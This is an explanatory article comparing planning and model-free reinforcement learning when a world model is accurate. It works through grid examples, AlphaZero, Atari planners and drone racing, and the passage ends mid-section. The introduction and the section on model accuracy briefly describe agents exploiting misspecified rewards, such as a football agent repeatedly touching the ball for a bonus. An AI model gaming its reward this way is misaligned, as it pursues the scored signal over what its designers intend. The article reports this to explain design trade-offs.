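# Planning or model-free reinforcement learning when the world model is accurate, and what the choice means for safety

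## World models, planning and model-free learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards. The system takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Planning is the older approach. A planning system starts with a way to predict what its actions will do, and uses those predictions to search for a good course of action. Both are based on dynamic programming, a body of mathematics that Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s, and they overlap enough that distinguishing them takes some care.

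Suppose a system can already predict the effects of its actions accurately, using the rules of chess or a good physics engine, for example. It can search through those predictions every time it has to move, or it can practise in simulation for as long as the computing budget allows and then act on what it has learnt without searching. Which works better depends on the task and on that budget. The choice may also matter for safety, because a system that searches far ahead for reward can find ways to get it that nobody intended.

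### A grid of five squares

A toy problem from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the basic terms. It has five squares in a column. The top square is a dead end, the bottom square is the goal, and entering either one ends the episode. The three squares between them are numbered 1 to 3 from the top, and from each of these the agent (whatever does the acting) can move up or down. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives a reward of 0.

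The agent's current square is the *state*, its move is the *action*, and the payment is the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action; here the best one is "always go down". A *world model* is anything that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. For this grid, a table with six lines is enough. Some world models list every possible outcome with its probability. Others produce one outcome at a time, like a program that simulates dice rolls, and these are often much easier to write.

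Rewards tend to arrive late, so an agent needs some measure of how good a state is before it receives them. The *value function* gives the total reward that the agent can expect from each state onward. That total usually includes a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward on the present move counts in full, a reward on the next move is multiplied by γ, a reward on the move after that by γ², and so on. The table shows the value of each move in the grid for three choices of γ, assuming that the agent plays perfectly afterwards.

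| Move | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square 3, down | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square 3, up | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Square 2, down | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Square 2, up | 0 | 0.729 | 1 |
| Square 1, down | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Square 1, up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so in squares 1 and 2 the agent has no reason to prefer either direction. With γ = 1, the goal is worth the same at any distance, so from square 2, going up first is worth exactly as much as going straight down. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route has the highest value. The designer has to choose both γ and the reward, and Murphy treats both as statements of what behaviour the designer wants.

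The best value available in each square obeys a rule known as the Bellman optimality equation:

V∗(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ E[V∗(s′)] ]

Here s is the current state, a is an action, R(s, a) is the expected reward, s′ is the next state, and E takes the average over the possible next states. The equation expresses the sum of discounted rewards over the whole future in terms of one step: the value of a state under the best policy is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states it might lead to. In square 2 with γ = 0.9, moving down gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and moving up gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the value of the square is 0.9.

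An agent with a world model can solve this equation before it moves. *Value iteration* starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to all of them. Square 3 gets its value of 1 after one sweep, square 2 gets 0.9 after two, and square 1 gets 0.81 after three.

*Q-learning* learns the same values without a model. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every move, and after each step it shifts the estimate for the move just made towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the state just reached. In Murphy's worked example, the first trip that ends in the goal sets the value of moving down from square 3. The second trip passes a value of 0.9 back to square 2, and the third passes 0.81 back to square 1. Value iteration spreads the values at the same pace, but the Q-learning agent has to make three actual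 trips to learn them.

On five squares the difference hardly matters. But the work of computing an exact solution grows with the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables in each state. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but nobody has enough computing power to work out all of those moves exactly. Even with an accurate model, finding the best action takes computation. Two ways to do it are to search at the moment of acting and to train beforehand.

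### Where the model comes from

Discussions of planning and model-free learning often treat three separate decisions as one: where the world model comes from, when the system does its computing, and how many steps it looks ahead.

People supply a *given simulator*, such as the rules of a game, an emulator or a physics engine, while a program fits a *learned model* to data from the environment. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) shows that either kind of world model can be combined freely with other design choices. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, searches using given rules and also learns a policy and a value function. Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton published in 1990, learns its model as well as a policy or value function. Embed2Control learns a model and plans with it afresh each time, without storing a general policy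 or value function.

Moerland and colleagues define a model by reversible access, meaning that a program can return to the same state any number of times and try a different action. A model-free learner has to continue from whatever state its last action led to, much as people do.

A policy trained inside a simulator can still be model-free. The simulator supplies states and rewards, and the learning algorithm treats them as it would treat readings from a real machine, without ever running the simulator forward to compare two actions. OpenAI, for example, used a simulator to train a controller for a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, but the learning algorithm did not use the simulator to look ahead. Murphy puts the training data at 100 simulated years and cites the project as an example of how much data model-free methods use.

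Many simulators can reload a saved state, which blurs the line between planning and model-free learning. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, ask separately whether an algorithm receives the model and whether it can jump between states at will. An algorithm that can do neither must learn everything along one long path. Most reinforcement learning is close to that case, except that it usually jumps back to the start after each episode. An algorithm that repeatedly reloads the same state to compare actions has in effect begun to use a model.

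The label "model-free" can be misleading. On one of their test grids, Georgiev and colleagues ran an algorithm that wandered until it had mapped every move, then applied Dijkstra's shortest-path method to the map. It finished about 135 times faster than the fastest version of Q-learning and needed about 23 times fewer actions. They call it "model-free Dijkstra" because it did not receive the model in advance, but it is planning over a learned model in the ordinary sense. The grid also favored this method because it was small and deterministic, so trying each move once was enough to learn the model perfectly.

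### When the computing happens

*Decision-time planning* starts when the agent reaches a state and ends when it chooses one action. On its turn, AlphaZero, for example, builds a tree of possible continuations using Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores promising branches. It scores the positions at the edge of the tree with its value function, plays one move, and searches again after the opponent replies.

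*Background planning* uses the world model during training to improve a policy that later acts without search. In Dyna-Q, the version of Dyna built on Q-learning, the agent takes a real step, updates its estimate, and records the outcome in its model. Then it picks remembered moves at random, looks up their outcomes in the model, and applies the same update to each. On the grid, after one successful trip from square 1, these extra updates can spread the values 0.9 and 0.81 back up the column before the second trip begins. To act, the agent looks up the best move in its table.

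Background planning and model-free training in a simulator can look almost identical, since both may use the same update formula. The difference is that Dyna-Q chooses which states and actions to query its model with, in any order, while a model-free learner uses experience in the order it occurs. AlphaZero combines decision-time and background planning, because it searches before each move and also trains its network to match the results of its searches. Alver and Precup (2022), in *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, classify any algorithm that plans online as a decision-time planner, which seems sensible.

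Alver and Precup also prove that a simple decision-time planner and Dyna-Q, both using exact tables instead of neural networks, end up with equally good policies once their models are good enough. In that setting, the timing of planning does not by itself determine how good the final policy is. If one method beats the other, something else must be the cause, such as neural network errors or too little computing time.

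The origin of the model and the timing of the computation seem linked for historical reasons. Researchers developed decision-time planning for problems with an exact model and time to think, such as chess and Go, and background planning for problems where the agent had to learn its model, such as video games. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, departed from this pattern by using a learned model for decision-time search. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists MuZero and PlaNet, another agent with a learned model, as notable cases of decision-time planning.

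### How far ahead the system looks

*Lookahead depth* is the number of future steps that a planner simulates before it relies on a value estimate. If the agent starts in square 1 with all its value estimates at zero, it finds no reward in either direction at depth 2 and needs depth 3 to find the goal. With correct values, depth 1 is enough, because going down is worth 0.81 and going up is worth nothing. Good estimates can replace deep search, which is useful because the computation that search requires grows quickly with depth. With ten actions per step and no randomness, a full search to depth 5 covers 100,000 sequences.

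People often call this depth the planning *horizon*, and the word causes trouble. Murphy uses it for the depth of a search and, elsewhere, for the fixed length of a task. A third use concerns discounting. Consider a warehouse robot whose shift lasts 10,000 steps, whose designers have set γ = 0.99, and whose planner simulates 5 steps at a time:

- The *task length* is 10,000 steps, the duration of the whole job.
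- The *discount horizon* is 1/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps, a rough measure of how far off a reward can be and still count for much.
- The lookahead depth is 5 steps.

Rewards beyond the discount horizon still count, but less the further away they are. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%, and a reward at the end of the shift for practically nothing when the shift begins. Murphy interprets γ as a chance of survival: the agent behaves as if each step had a probability of 1 − γ of being its last. The horizon's duration depends on how long each step takes. If a step takes a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds.

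With a lookahead of 5, the robot can still act on consequences far beyond the steps it simulates, if the trained value function reflects them. If it earns a steady reward at every step, the five simulated steps contribute about 5% of the discounted total, and the other 95% comes from the value estimate at the end of the search. A policy with no lookahead can likewise pursue rewards 100 steps away.

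Georgiev and colleagues object to discounting altogether. They regard γ as an arbitrary number with little engineering meaning, and they work out conditions under which it stops an agent from reaching its goal. They would rather minimise the true, undiscounted cost and end the task when the agent reaches the goal. For example, suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it idles, and the only way to its goal starts with a move that has a cost of 150. At γ = 0.99, idling forever has a total discounted cost of only 100, so the robot never sets off, even though the undiscounted cost of idling grows without limit.

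### What an accurate model is accurate about

A chess program has exact information about how the pieces move, what counts as a win, and where every piece stands. Chess is a slightly favorable example because most tasks do not supply all three, and "accurate" can refer to any one of them.

A model has correct *dynamics* if it predicts the right next state, or the right probabilities if chance is involved. This is what "correct" usually means, but it can be stricter than necessary for choosing actions. Alver and Precup use a weaker standard, *value equivalence*: every policy that is optimal in the model must also be optimal in the real environment. A driving model that gets the clouds wrong could still meet this standard. MuZero uses a related approach, with a model trained to predict rewards, values and good moves.

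A world model can predict the reward signal perfectly even when the reward is misspecified, meaning that it differs from what the designers want. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball. The agent might learn to touch the ball, step away and touch it again instead of trying to win. A more accurate model of the physics would not fix this, because the agent would still be maximising the wrong reward.

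An agent with an accurate model may still not know the *current state*. A poker program can have the correct rules and payoffs but cannot see the other players' cards, and a robot in a maze may face a door that looks like a dozen others. With a known model, the agent can in principle keep a *belief state*, which is a probability for each situation it might be in, update it with Bayes' rule after every observation, and choose the best action given those probabilities. Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable". A common substitute is a policy with memory, which uses a neural network to summarise past observations. This often works well, but such policies typically do not plan to gather information, for example by walking back to check which door this is, because they do not explicitly represent the agent's uncertainty.

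## The case for planning with an accurate model

An accurate model, the right reward and a known current state together determine which actions are best. A model-free learner trained inside such a model has to find out by trial and error what a planner could compute directly. A planner can also spend more computation on a hard decision than on an easy one, whereas an ordinary trained network does about the same amount for every input. And when the designers change the goal, the planner in principle needs only a new reward function, because the rules of the environment stay the same.

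How strong these arguments are depends on the kind of planner, because value iteration, model predictive control and Monte Carlo tree search use a model in different ways.

### Solving every state at once

Value iteration, which solved the five-square grid in three sweeps, works on the whole problem before the agent moves. On larger problems it keeps sweeping until no value changes by more than a small amount. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so cutting the error to 1% of its starting size takes at most 44 sweeps when γ = 0.9 and at most about 460 when γ = 0.99.

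The column of five squares shows why a planner can adapt easily when its goal changes. Suppose the designers swap the two ends, so that the top square gives a reward of 1 and the bottom square is the dead end. The planner changes two entries in its model and has the right values after three sweeps. A Q-learning agent's table still has higher values for going down, and the agent has to make enough new trips to overwrite them.

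The grid experiments by Georgiev and colleagues measured how much slower trial and error can be than planning. Once their "model-free Dijkstra" has mapped a grid, it plans quickly because Dijkstra's algorithm settles the squares in order of path cost instead of sweeping over them repeatedly. It had a 135-fold advantage in time over purely greedy Q-learning, which always takes the move that currently looks best. On two other grids, the time ratios against the same learner were about 38 and 460, based on the appendix figures.

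These ratios depend on what counts as finished. On the grid where the factor was 135, greedy Q-learning had the correct cost from the starting square about halfway through its run, and measuring only to that point would cut the factor to about 69. But greedy Q-learning never found the correct costs for every square. The fastest version that reliably did so took random moves 90% of the time, and model-free Dijkstra beat that version by a factor of about 250.

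The advantage looks much smaller once moves become slightly unreliable. Trying each move once is no longer enough to learn the model, so Georgiev and colleagues gave value iteration the exact probabilities and compared it with Q-learning on grids where a move went as intended 99.9% of the time. They describe a gap of about two orders of magnitude, but their run times for two of the grids show a gap of only two or three times between the quicker form of value iteration and the fastest version of Q-learning that converged everywhere. But at 99% reliability, Q-learning stopped converging to the correct values across those grids, even with 10,000 episodes, while value iteration was barely affected.

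Large problems have too many states for a planner to sweep over all of them. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, gives about 10⁴⁷ states for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi (Japanese chess). A computer that updated a trillion chess positions a second would need 10³⁵ seconds for one sweep, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. On problems this large, a planner has to concentrate on the states that matter for the present decision.

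### Planning a few steps, then planning again

*Model predictive control* (MPC) does this by looking for a short sequence of actions from the current state. It is common in engineering, where actions are often continuous quantities such as motor torques, and it repeats a simple loop:

1. Read the current state.
2. Propose many action sequences, each k steps long.
3. Run each sequence through the model and compute its score, r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ). The r terms are the simulated rewards, and V(sₖ) estimates the value of the state where the sequence ends.
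4. Execute the first action of the best sequence, discard the rest, and go back to the start.

A planner can propose action sequences in several ways. *Random shooting* draws them at random and keeps the best. The *cross-entropy method* draws a batch, keeps the few with the highest scores, draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to those few, and repeats. Neither is guaranteed to find the best sequence, but both only need to run the model forward.

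Replanning after every step lets an agent respond to changes, even though it discards most of each plan. If the warehouse robot from the previous section plans five steps and someone leaves a box in its path after the second step, the robot can replan to go round it. Even when nothing unexpected happens, each new plan reaches one step further than the last.

If MPC scores plans using only simulated rewards, designers can also change its goal by replacing the reward function, and the change takes effect at the next decision. This works less well when the score includes a trained value estimate, V, because V was fitted to the old reward and still gives high scores to states that were good for the old goal.

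### Growing a tree

In a board game the opponent replies to every move, so a fixed sequence of actions is not much use. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of moves and replies, and updates where to search next after each simulation. The version in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, uses a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, called the *prior*, and an estimate of who will win. Each simulation has four stages.

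**Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q + U until it leaves the tree. Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network favours and the search has not yet tried much:

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here P(s, a) is the prior for move a in position s, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have passed through that move, the sum runs over all moves b available in s, and c sets how much the search explores.

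**Expansion.** The program adds the new position to the tree, with a count of zero for each of its moves.

**Evaluation.** The network estimates the value of the new position. Older versions of MCTS, and some current ones, play out a simulated game from there instead.

**Backup.** The program passes this value back along the path and updates the count and average of every move on it.

For example, suppose two moves, A and B, have equal priors of 0.5, c is 1, and values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. After nine simulations, A has six visits with a total value of 3.0, and B has three visits with a total of 1.2. B has a lower average, but its larger bonus outweighs the difference, so the next simulation selects B. That simulation then follows a reply the search has not tried before, and the network gives the resulting position a value of 0.8 for the player choosing between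 A and B. The backup raises B's total to 2.0 over four visits.

| | Visits N | Total value | Average Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A before | 6 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.214 | 0.714 |
| B before | 3 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.775 |
| A after | 6 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.226 | 0.726 |
| B after | 4 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.316 | 0.816 |

The same backup records −0.8 for the reply, because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other. B's lead has grown, so the next simulation will also start with B. If later results are poor, B's average will fall and the search will return to A. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

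### What search adds in Go and chess

AlphaGo Zero also uses its searches as training data. It plays games against itself, searching before every move, and adjusts the network to bring its priors closer to the visit counts and its value estimate closer to the final result. The improved network then guides the next round of searches. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the final version this way for about 40 days and 29 million games (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

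They then entered it in a tournament twice, once with search and once as the network alone, which played the move it gave the highest probability. Strength is measured on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | 3,739 |
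| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network only | 3,055 |

Adding search to the bare network raised its rating by 2,130 Elo points. By the usual Elo formula, the bare network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, although nobody tests the formula on rating gaps that large. The full program had five seconds per move on a single machine with four of Google's TPU chips.

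The gap is good evidence that search helps a strong network when the model is exact, but it doesn't compare planning with model-free learning, because the bare network had also learnt from searches. The bare network's rating is also impressive, since without looking ahead it came within 100 points of a program that searched using 176 graphics processors. The 29 million games qualify the claim that a planner need not learn by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero could calculate from the rules exactly what each move would do to the board, but it still had to learn which positions were good.

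AlphaZero applies the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained the network to minimise

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted result v with the actual result z. The second pulls the network's move probabilities p towards the search probabilities π. The third discourages large network weights θ, and its constant c is separate from the one in the search. To play a new game, the program needed the game's rules and a new training run, with almost no other changes. This is less flexible than value iteration was on the grid. If someone kept the rules of Go but changed what counts as winning, the simulator would need a small edit and the network would need retraining.

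At one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016. Against Elmo, a champion shogi program, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8. Stockfish and Elmo are also planners, so these matches compare two ways of searching. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and evaluated them with a formula that people had designed and tuned. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 a second and relied on its network to choose which ones. The programs ran on very different hardware, so it is hard to say how much of the result is due to the method.

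Silver and colleagues also varied the thinking time, and AlphaZero gained more from extra time than either opponent did. The same trained network played better when the search ran longer, which supports the planners' claim about hard decisions.

### Planning with an Atari emulator

Like board games, Atari video games can be used to test planning with an accurate model, because the emulator that runs a game can also serve as its model. A planner can save the state of the machine, try some joystick moves, and reload. Guo, Singh and colleagues (2014) did this in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* with UCT, an older form of MCTS with no neural network. For most games, they simulated 10,000 trajectories of up to 300 steps before each action, or up to three million steps in total.

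They compared the planner with DeepMind's 2013 deep Q-network (DQN), a model-free agent that was then the best of those that could play in real time. They also trained networks to imitate the planner, and the last column of the table shows the one that did best on average. To train it, they let partly trained versions of the network play and recorded what the planner would have done in the situations that came up.

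| Game | DQN | Planner | Network trained on the planner's choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 7,233 | 5,388 |
| Breakout | 168 | 406 | 215 |
| Enduro | 470 | 788 | 601 |
| Pong | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 1,952 | 18,850 | 13,189 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 3,257 | 2,701 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 2,354 | 670 |

The planner had the highest score in every game, though only narrowly in Pong, where the maximum score is 21. It had no training and needed only small changes of settings between games. But it could read the emulator's memory, while DQN received only the last four screen frames. The network that imitated the planner had the same input and design as DQN, and still beat it in every game except Pong. So at least part of the planner's advantage remained without access to the memory during play.

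In Seaquest, a submarine can earn a large reward by collecting six divers and bringing them to the surface. This takes longer than the 300 steps the planner looked ahead, and the planner had no value function to estimate later rewards. As a result, neither the planner nor the network that copied it deliberately rescued divers.

DeepMind's Rainbow, a model-free agent from 2017, scored far above the original DQN and above the 2014 planner on most of these games. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, also model-free, passed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual test set. These agents trained on hundreds of millions of frames or more, but their scores showed that much of the gap in the table came from the weakness of early model-free learning. Guo and colleagues also expected the planner to score higher with more time per move, but they capped its search to keep the experiments' computing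 time manageable.

### When the rules are simpler than the solution

Even if better training can close the gap in Atari, *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) gives a reason to think that planners will keep an advantage on some problems. A problem can have very simple rules but a best policy so intricate that no network of reasonable size can represent it.

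In their example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. At every step the digits shift one place to the left and the first one drops off. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever the first digit is 1. It can either let the digits shift or take a small penalty to add 2⁻ᴴ after the shift, where H is the discount horizon. Ignoring carries, this addition flips the digit in place H.

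When H = 4 and the state is 0.10010, shifting the digits gives 0.0010. Adding 2⁻⁴ gives 0.0011, whose last 1 will reach the front three steps later and earn a reward. So the agent should add when the digit in place H + 1 is 0, and not otherwise.

That policy is simple to state in terms of digits, but as a function of the number itself, it switches repeatedly between the two actions as the number moves from 0 to 1. A graph of the environment's rules needs at most three straight pieces for each action, while a graph of the best policy needs 2ᴴ⁺¹, which is 2,048 pieces for a discount horizon H of 10 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for a horizon of 100. Dong and colleagues prove that any policy earning at least 92% of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. To represent such a policy, a network with a fixed number of layers would need a width that also grows exponentially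 with H.

Looking ahead lets the agent use a simpler value function. If it simulates k steps before consulting the function, the function can have 2ᵏ times fewer pieces and still produce the best policy. The agent can therefore use a smaller network, but each decision takes more computation. With two actions available at each step, an exhaustive search over k steps must check 2ᵏ sequences.

Go has a rough real-life counterpart in the *ladder*, where one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. Every move is forced, and the result can depend on a single stone at the far end. Each step is trivial to simulate, and human beginners learn ladders early. AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training, even though it searched before every move. This fits the argument about networks, but it also shows that a search with a limited number of simulations can miss something simple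 if it is enough moves ahead.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether the effect is limited to problems built to show it. They generated 1,000 random problems with rules of at most four pieces and a length of 10 steps, and 8.6% had a best policy with more than 100 pieces. With a generator designed to make the rules fluctuate more, 68.7% had over 1,000. On one of these problems, DQN did not get close to the best reward even with 16,384 hidden units and a million trajectories. Two methods that used a learned model for background planning also failed, since they too had to store the answer in a network. Looking three steps ahead with a learned model was enough to get close to the best reward.

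This helps explain when the timing of planning matters. Alver and Precup's result, that decision-time and background planning end up equally good, assumes exact tables, and a network may be unable to represent what a table could. But the network that failed may have been too small, since the best value function for that problem has about 40,000 pieces and a network with one hidden layer of 16,384 units can produce at most 16,385.

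The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Dong and colleagues added a four-step planner, which runs the same loop as MPC, to agents controlling simulated bodies. It helped on a four-legged "ant" and a good deal on a humanoid, but did little on simpler bodies. They then looked for a realistic task whose best value function was too complicated for a large network, but didn't find one among the tasks they tried, which included several robot-arm and hand tasks. On these tasks the planner sped up learning, but it didn't improve results further once a strong model-free method had trained for long enough. The theory shows that networks can fail to represent the best value function, but as of that paper the clear cases were all artificial. The value function can also be simpler than the model, for example when most of what the model has to predict doesn't affect the reward.

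### The cost of each decision

The most practical objection to planning is the computation it requires before every action. In the Atari experiments, the planner took seconds to choose an action, while the trained network took about a ten-thousandth of a second, making it at least 10,000 times faster. Most of the games ran at 60 frames a second and required an action every four frames, or about every 67 milliseconds. The planner could play only because the emulator was paused while it planned. Recording 800 plays of a game to train the imitating networks took a few days on a multicore computer.

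AlphaGo Zero's search was more efficient because its network directed it to promising moves. During training, 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, or a quarter of a millisecond each, which is fast enough for Go. At the same rate, a robot that issues 100 commands a second would have time for only 40 simulations per command, and it might not be able to carry the four TPUs that AlphaGo Zero used.

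A planner can limit the computation spent on each decision by stopping a search early and using the best action found so far, saving long searches for difficult moments, or simulating a few steps and estimating the rest with a value function. Long searches are also easy to justify when decisions are rare and important, such as a minute spent on a move in a championship game. They are harder to justify for a system that makes similar decisions millions of times a day, because each search repeats much of the work of the last one. The natural alternative is *amortisation*, which means doing the computation once in training so that later decisions require little.

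Search can also make training require a lot of compute. AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish after only four hours, but it used 5,000 TPUs to generate games, with a search before every move, and another 64 to train the network.

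## The case for training a policy inside the model

A model-free learner in AlphaZero's place would choose each move with a single pass through its network, without searching. It would probably need more games, because it would learn less from each one by trial and error. This need for experience is the usual objection to model-free learning. The objection is serious for physical robots, because their practice can't be sped up and repeated falls eventually break them.

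In a fast, accurate simulator, gathering experience takes only computing time. A program can run hundreds of copies of the simulator at once, and crashes do no damage. OpenAI's robot hand could get its 100 years of practice only in this way. The computing time can also be short. *CTBC* (2025), a paper on a wheeled robot that climbs obstacles, cites a walking policy that took 20 minutes to train and then worked on a physical robot without further training. An accurate model therefore removes much of the planner's advantage in data. The remaining differences are how much computing each method needs and how well it acts.

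### One policy-gradient update

A *policy-gradient* method adjusts a policy directly. The policy chooses its moves at random, with adjustable probabilities. The method runs some simulated episodes and then makes the moves from high-reward episodes more likely, following the formula

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × R ]

Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, J(θ) is the average total reward the policy earns, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability it gave to the move it made at step t, and R is the discounted total reward for the whole episode. The symbol ∇ means the slope with respect to θ, which shows how to change θ to increase the quantity after it.

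The five-square grid is small enough to do an update by hand. Give the policy one number for each of the three middle squares, θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, and let the probability of moving down be 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). All three numbers start at 0, so up and down are equally likely. At that point the slope of log π is 0.5 for a move down and −0.5 for a move up. With γ = 0.9, one update goes as follows:

1. Run two episodes from square 2. In the first, the agent moves down twice and reaches the goal, for a total of 0.9. In the second, it moves up twice and reaches the dead end, for a total of 0.
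2. Multiply the slope for each move by the total for its episode. The first episode gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for both θ₂ and θ₃. The second gives 0 for θ₂ and θ₁.
3. Average over the two episodes, which gives 0.225 for θ₂ and θ₃ and 0 for θ₁.
4. Add these amounts to the policy's numbers, using a step size of 1. The probability of moving down from squares 2 and 3 rises from 50% to about 56%.
5. Discard both episodes and run new ones with the new policy.

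The failed episode had no effect, which seems wasteful. Most methods fix this by subtracting a *baseline*, such as the average total, from R. The average here is 0.45, so the successful episode counts as 0.45 and the failed one as −0.45. The failure now makes moving up less likely, and the probability of moving down from square 1 rises to about 53% even though the agent never tried it.

The estimates are still noisy, because every move in an episode gets the same credit. Suppose the agent goes down, up, down and down again, for a total of 0.729. The good move and the bad move from square 3 cancel, so without a baseline this episode leaves θ₃ unchanged. The method needs so much experience because only the average over many episodes separates good moves from bad ones.

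The formula contains no term for the environment's dynamics. The probability of an episode depends on them, but changing θ doesn't change how the environment responds to a given move, so those terms drop out of the slope. The learner therefore only needs a simulator that runs, and the simulator can include collisions, random gusts of wind and rewards that jump from one value to another, all of which cause trouble for planners that rely on smooth equations.

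### When training pays for itself

Suppose training a policy costs T seconds of computing, each search costs s seconds and each use of the trained policy costs p seconds. Training breaks even after N decisions, where

N = T / (s − p)

Suppose, using invented figures, that training takes 1,000 hours on one processor, or 3.6 million seconds. On the same processor, a search takes 0.4 seconds per decision and the trained network takes 0.001. Then N = 3,600,000 / 0.399, or about 9 million decisions.

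| Illustrative user | Decisions | Time to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess program in a 100-game match | About 6,000 in total | Never |
| One warehouse robot | 1 a second | About 104 days |
| 1,000 warehouse robots sharing a policy | 1,000 a second | About 2.5 hours |

Frequent changes of goal weaken the case for training. If the designers rewrite the reward every week and have to retrain from scratch, a single robot makes only about 600,000 decisions between changes and would do better to search. The fleet makes about 600 million, which would still be enough to justify training.

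This calculation assumes that both methods act equally well and that the planner needs no training, though AlphaZero's did. It also leaves out deadlines, which can rule out long searches regardless of the total computation.

### Racing drones against planners

Drone racing is a hard test of both methods, because a drone at full speed has little time to compute each action and little room for error. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a trained policy with two planners on a track with seven gates.

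*Trajectory tracking* takes hours to compute the fastest possible flight through the gates, then uses MPC to follow it. *Contouring control* starts from a rougher path that takes little time to compute. During the flight, it uses MPC to make as much progress along the path as it can without straying far from it.

The trained policy has no reference path. It is a small network with two layers of 256 units, and its inputs are the drone's velocity and orientation and the positions of the next two gates. Song and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. At each step the reward was

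r = (previous distance to the gate) − (new distance to the gate) − 0.01 × (rotation rate)

with a penalty of 10 for a collision and a bonus of 10 for finishing. A drone flying straight at a gate at 30 metres a second gets 0.3 metres closer in a hundredth of a second, so it earns 0.3 minus the small penalty for rotating. This "gate progress" reward is still a stand-in for lap time, which would give the learner only one signal per lap. Over the approach to a gate, the progress terms add up to the same distance however slowly the drone flies. The incentive to hurry comes from discounting and from the limited length of each training episode.

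All three controllers used the same simple model of the drone. Song and colleagues first tested them in a simulator based on that model, from 50 starting positions, with a 40-millisecond delay and random changes to thrust and drag. They then tested them in a more realistic simulator and finally on a physical drone.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
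| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Physical drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

When the model was most accurate, both planners flew faster laps than the policy but crashed or missed gates much more often. Their disadvantage grew as the model became less accurate. So the experiment is mainly evidence about models that are good but slightly wrong, as almost any model of a physical machine will be.

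Both planners, trajectory tracking and contouring control, can be safer if the drone flies more slowly. In earlier work, trajectory tracking completed every lap on the physical drone after engineers limited the thrust, but it took 6.12 seconds a lap. Contouring control averaged 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it at the track, whereas the policy needed no tuning on the physical drone.

On a more powerful drone, a trained policy completed all 15 of its laps and reached 108 kilometres an hour. On a second track, a policy trained for ten minutes on an ordinary workstation beat the best lap times of three professional pilots, including the 2019 Drone Racing League champion. The pilots had a week to practise. But the policy reacted faster than a person can and got its position from 36 motion-capture cameras around the arena, whereas the pilots had to judge theirs by eye.

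### A better objective

The policy might have won because reinforcement learning is better at optimising, or because it was optimising a more useful objective. Song and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out which.

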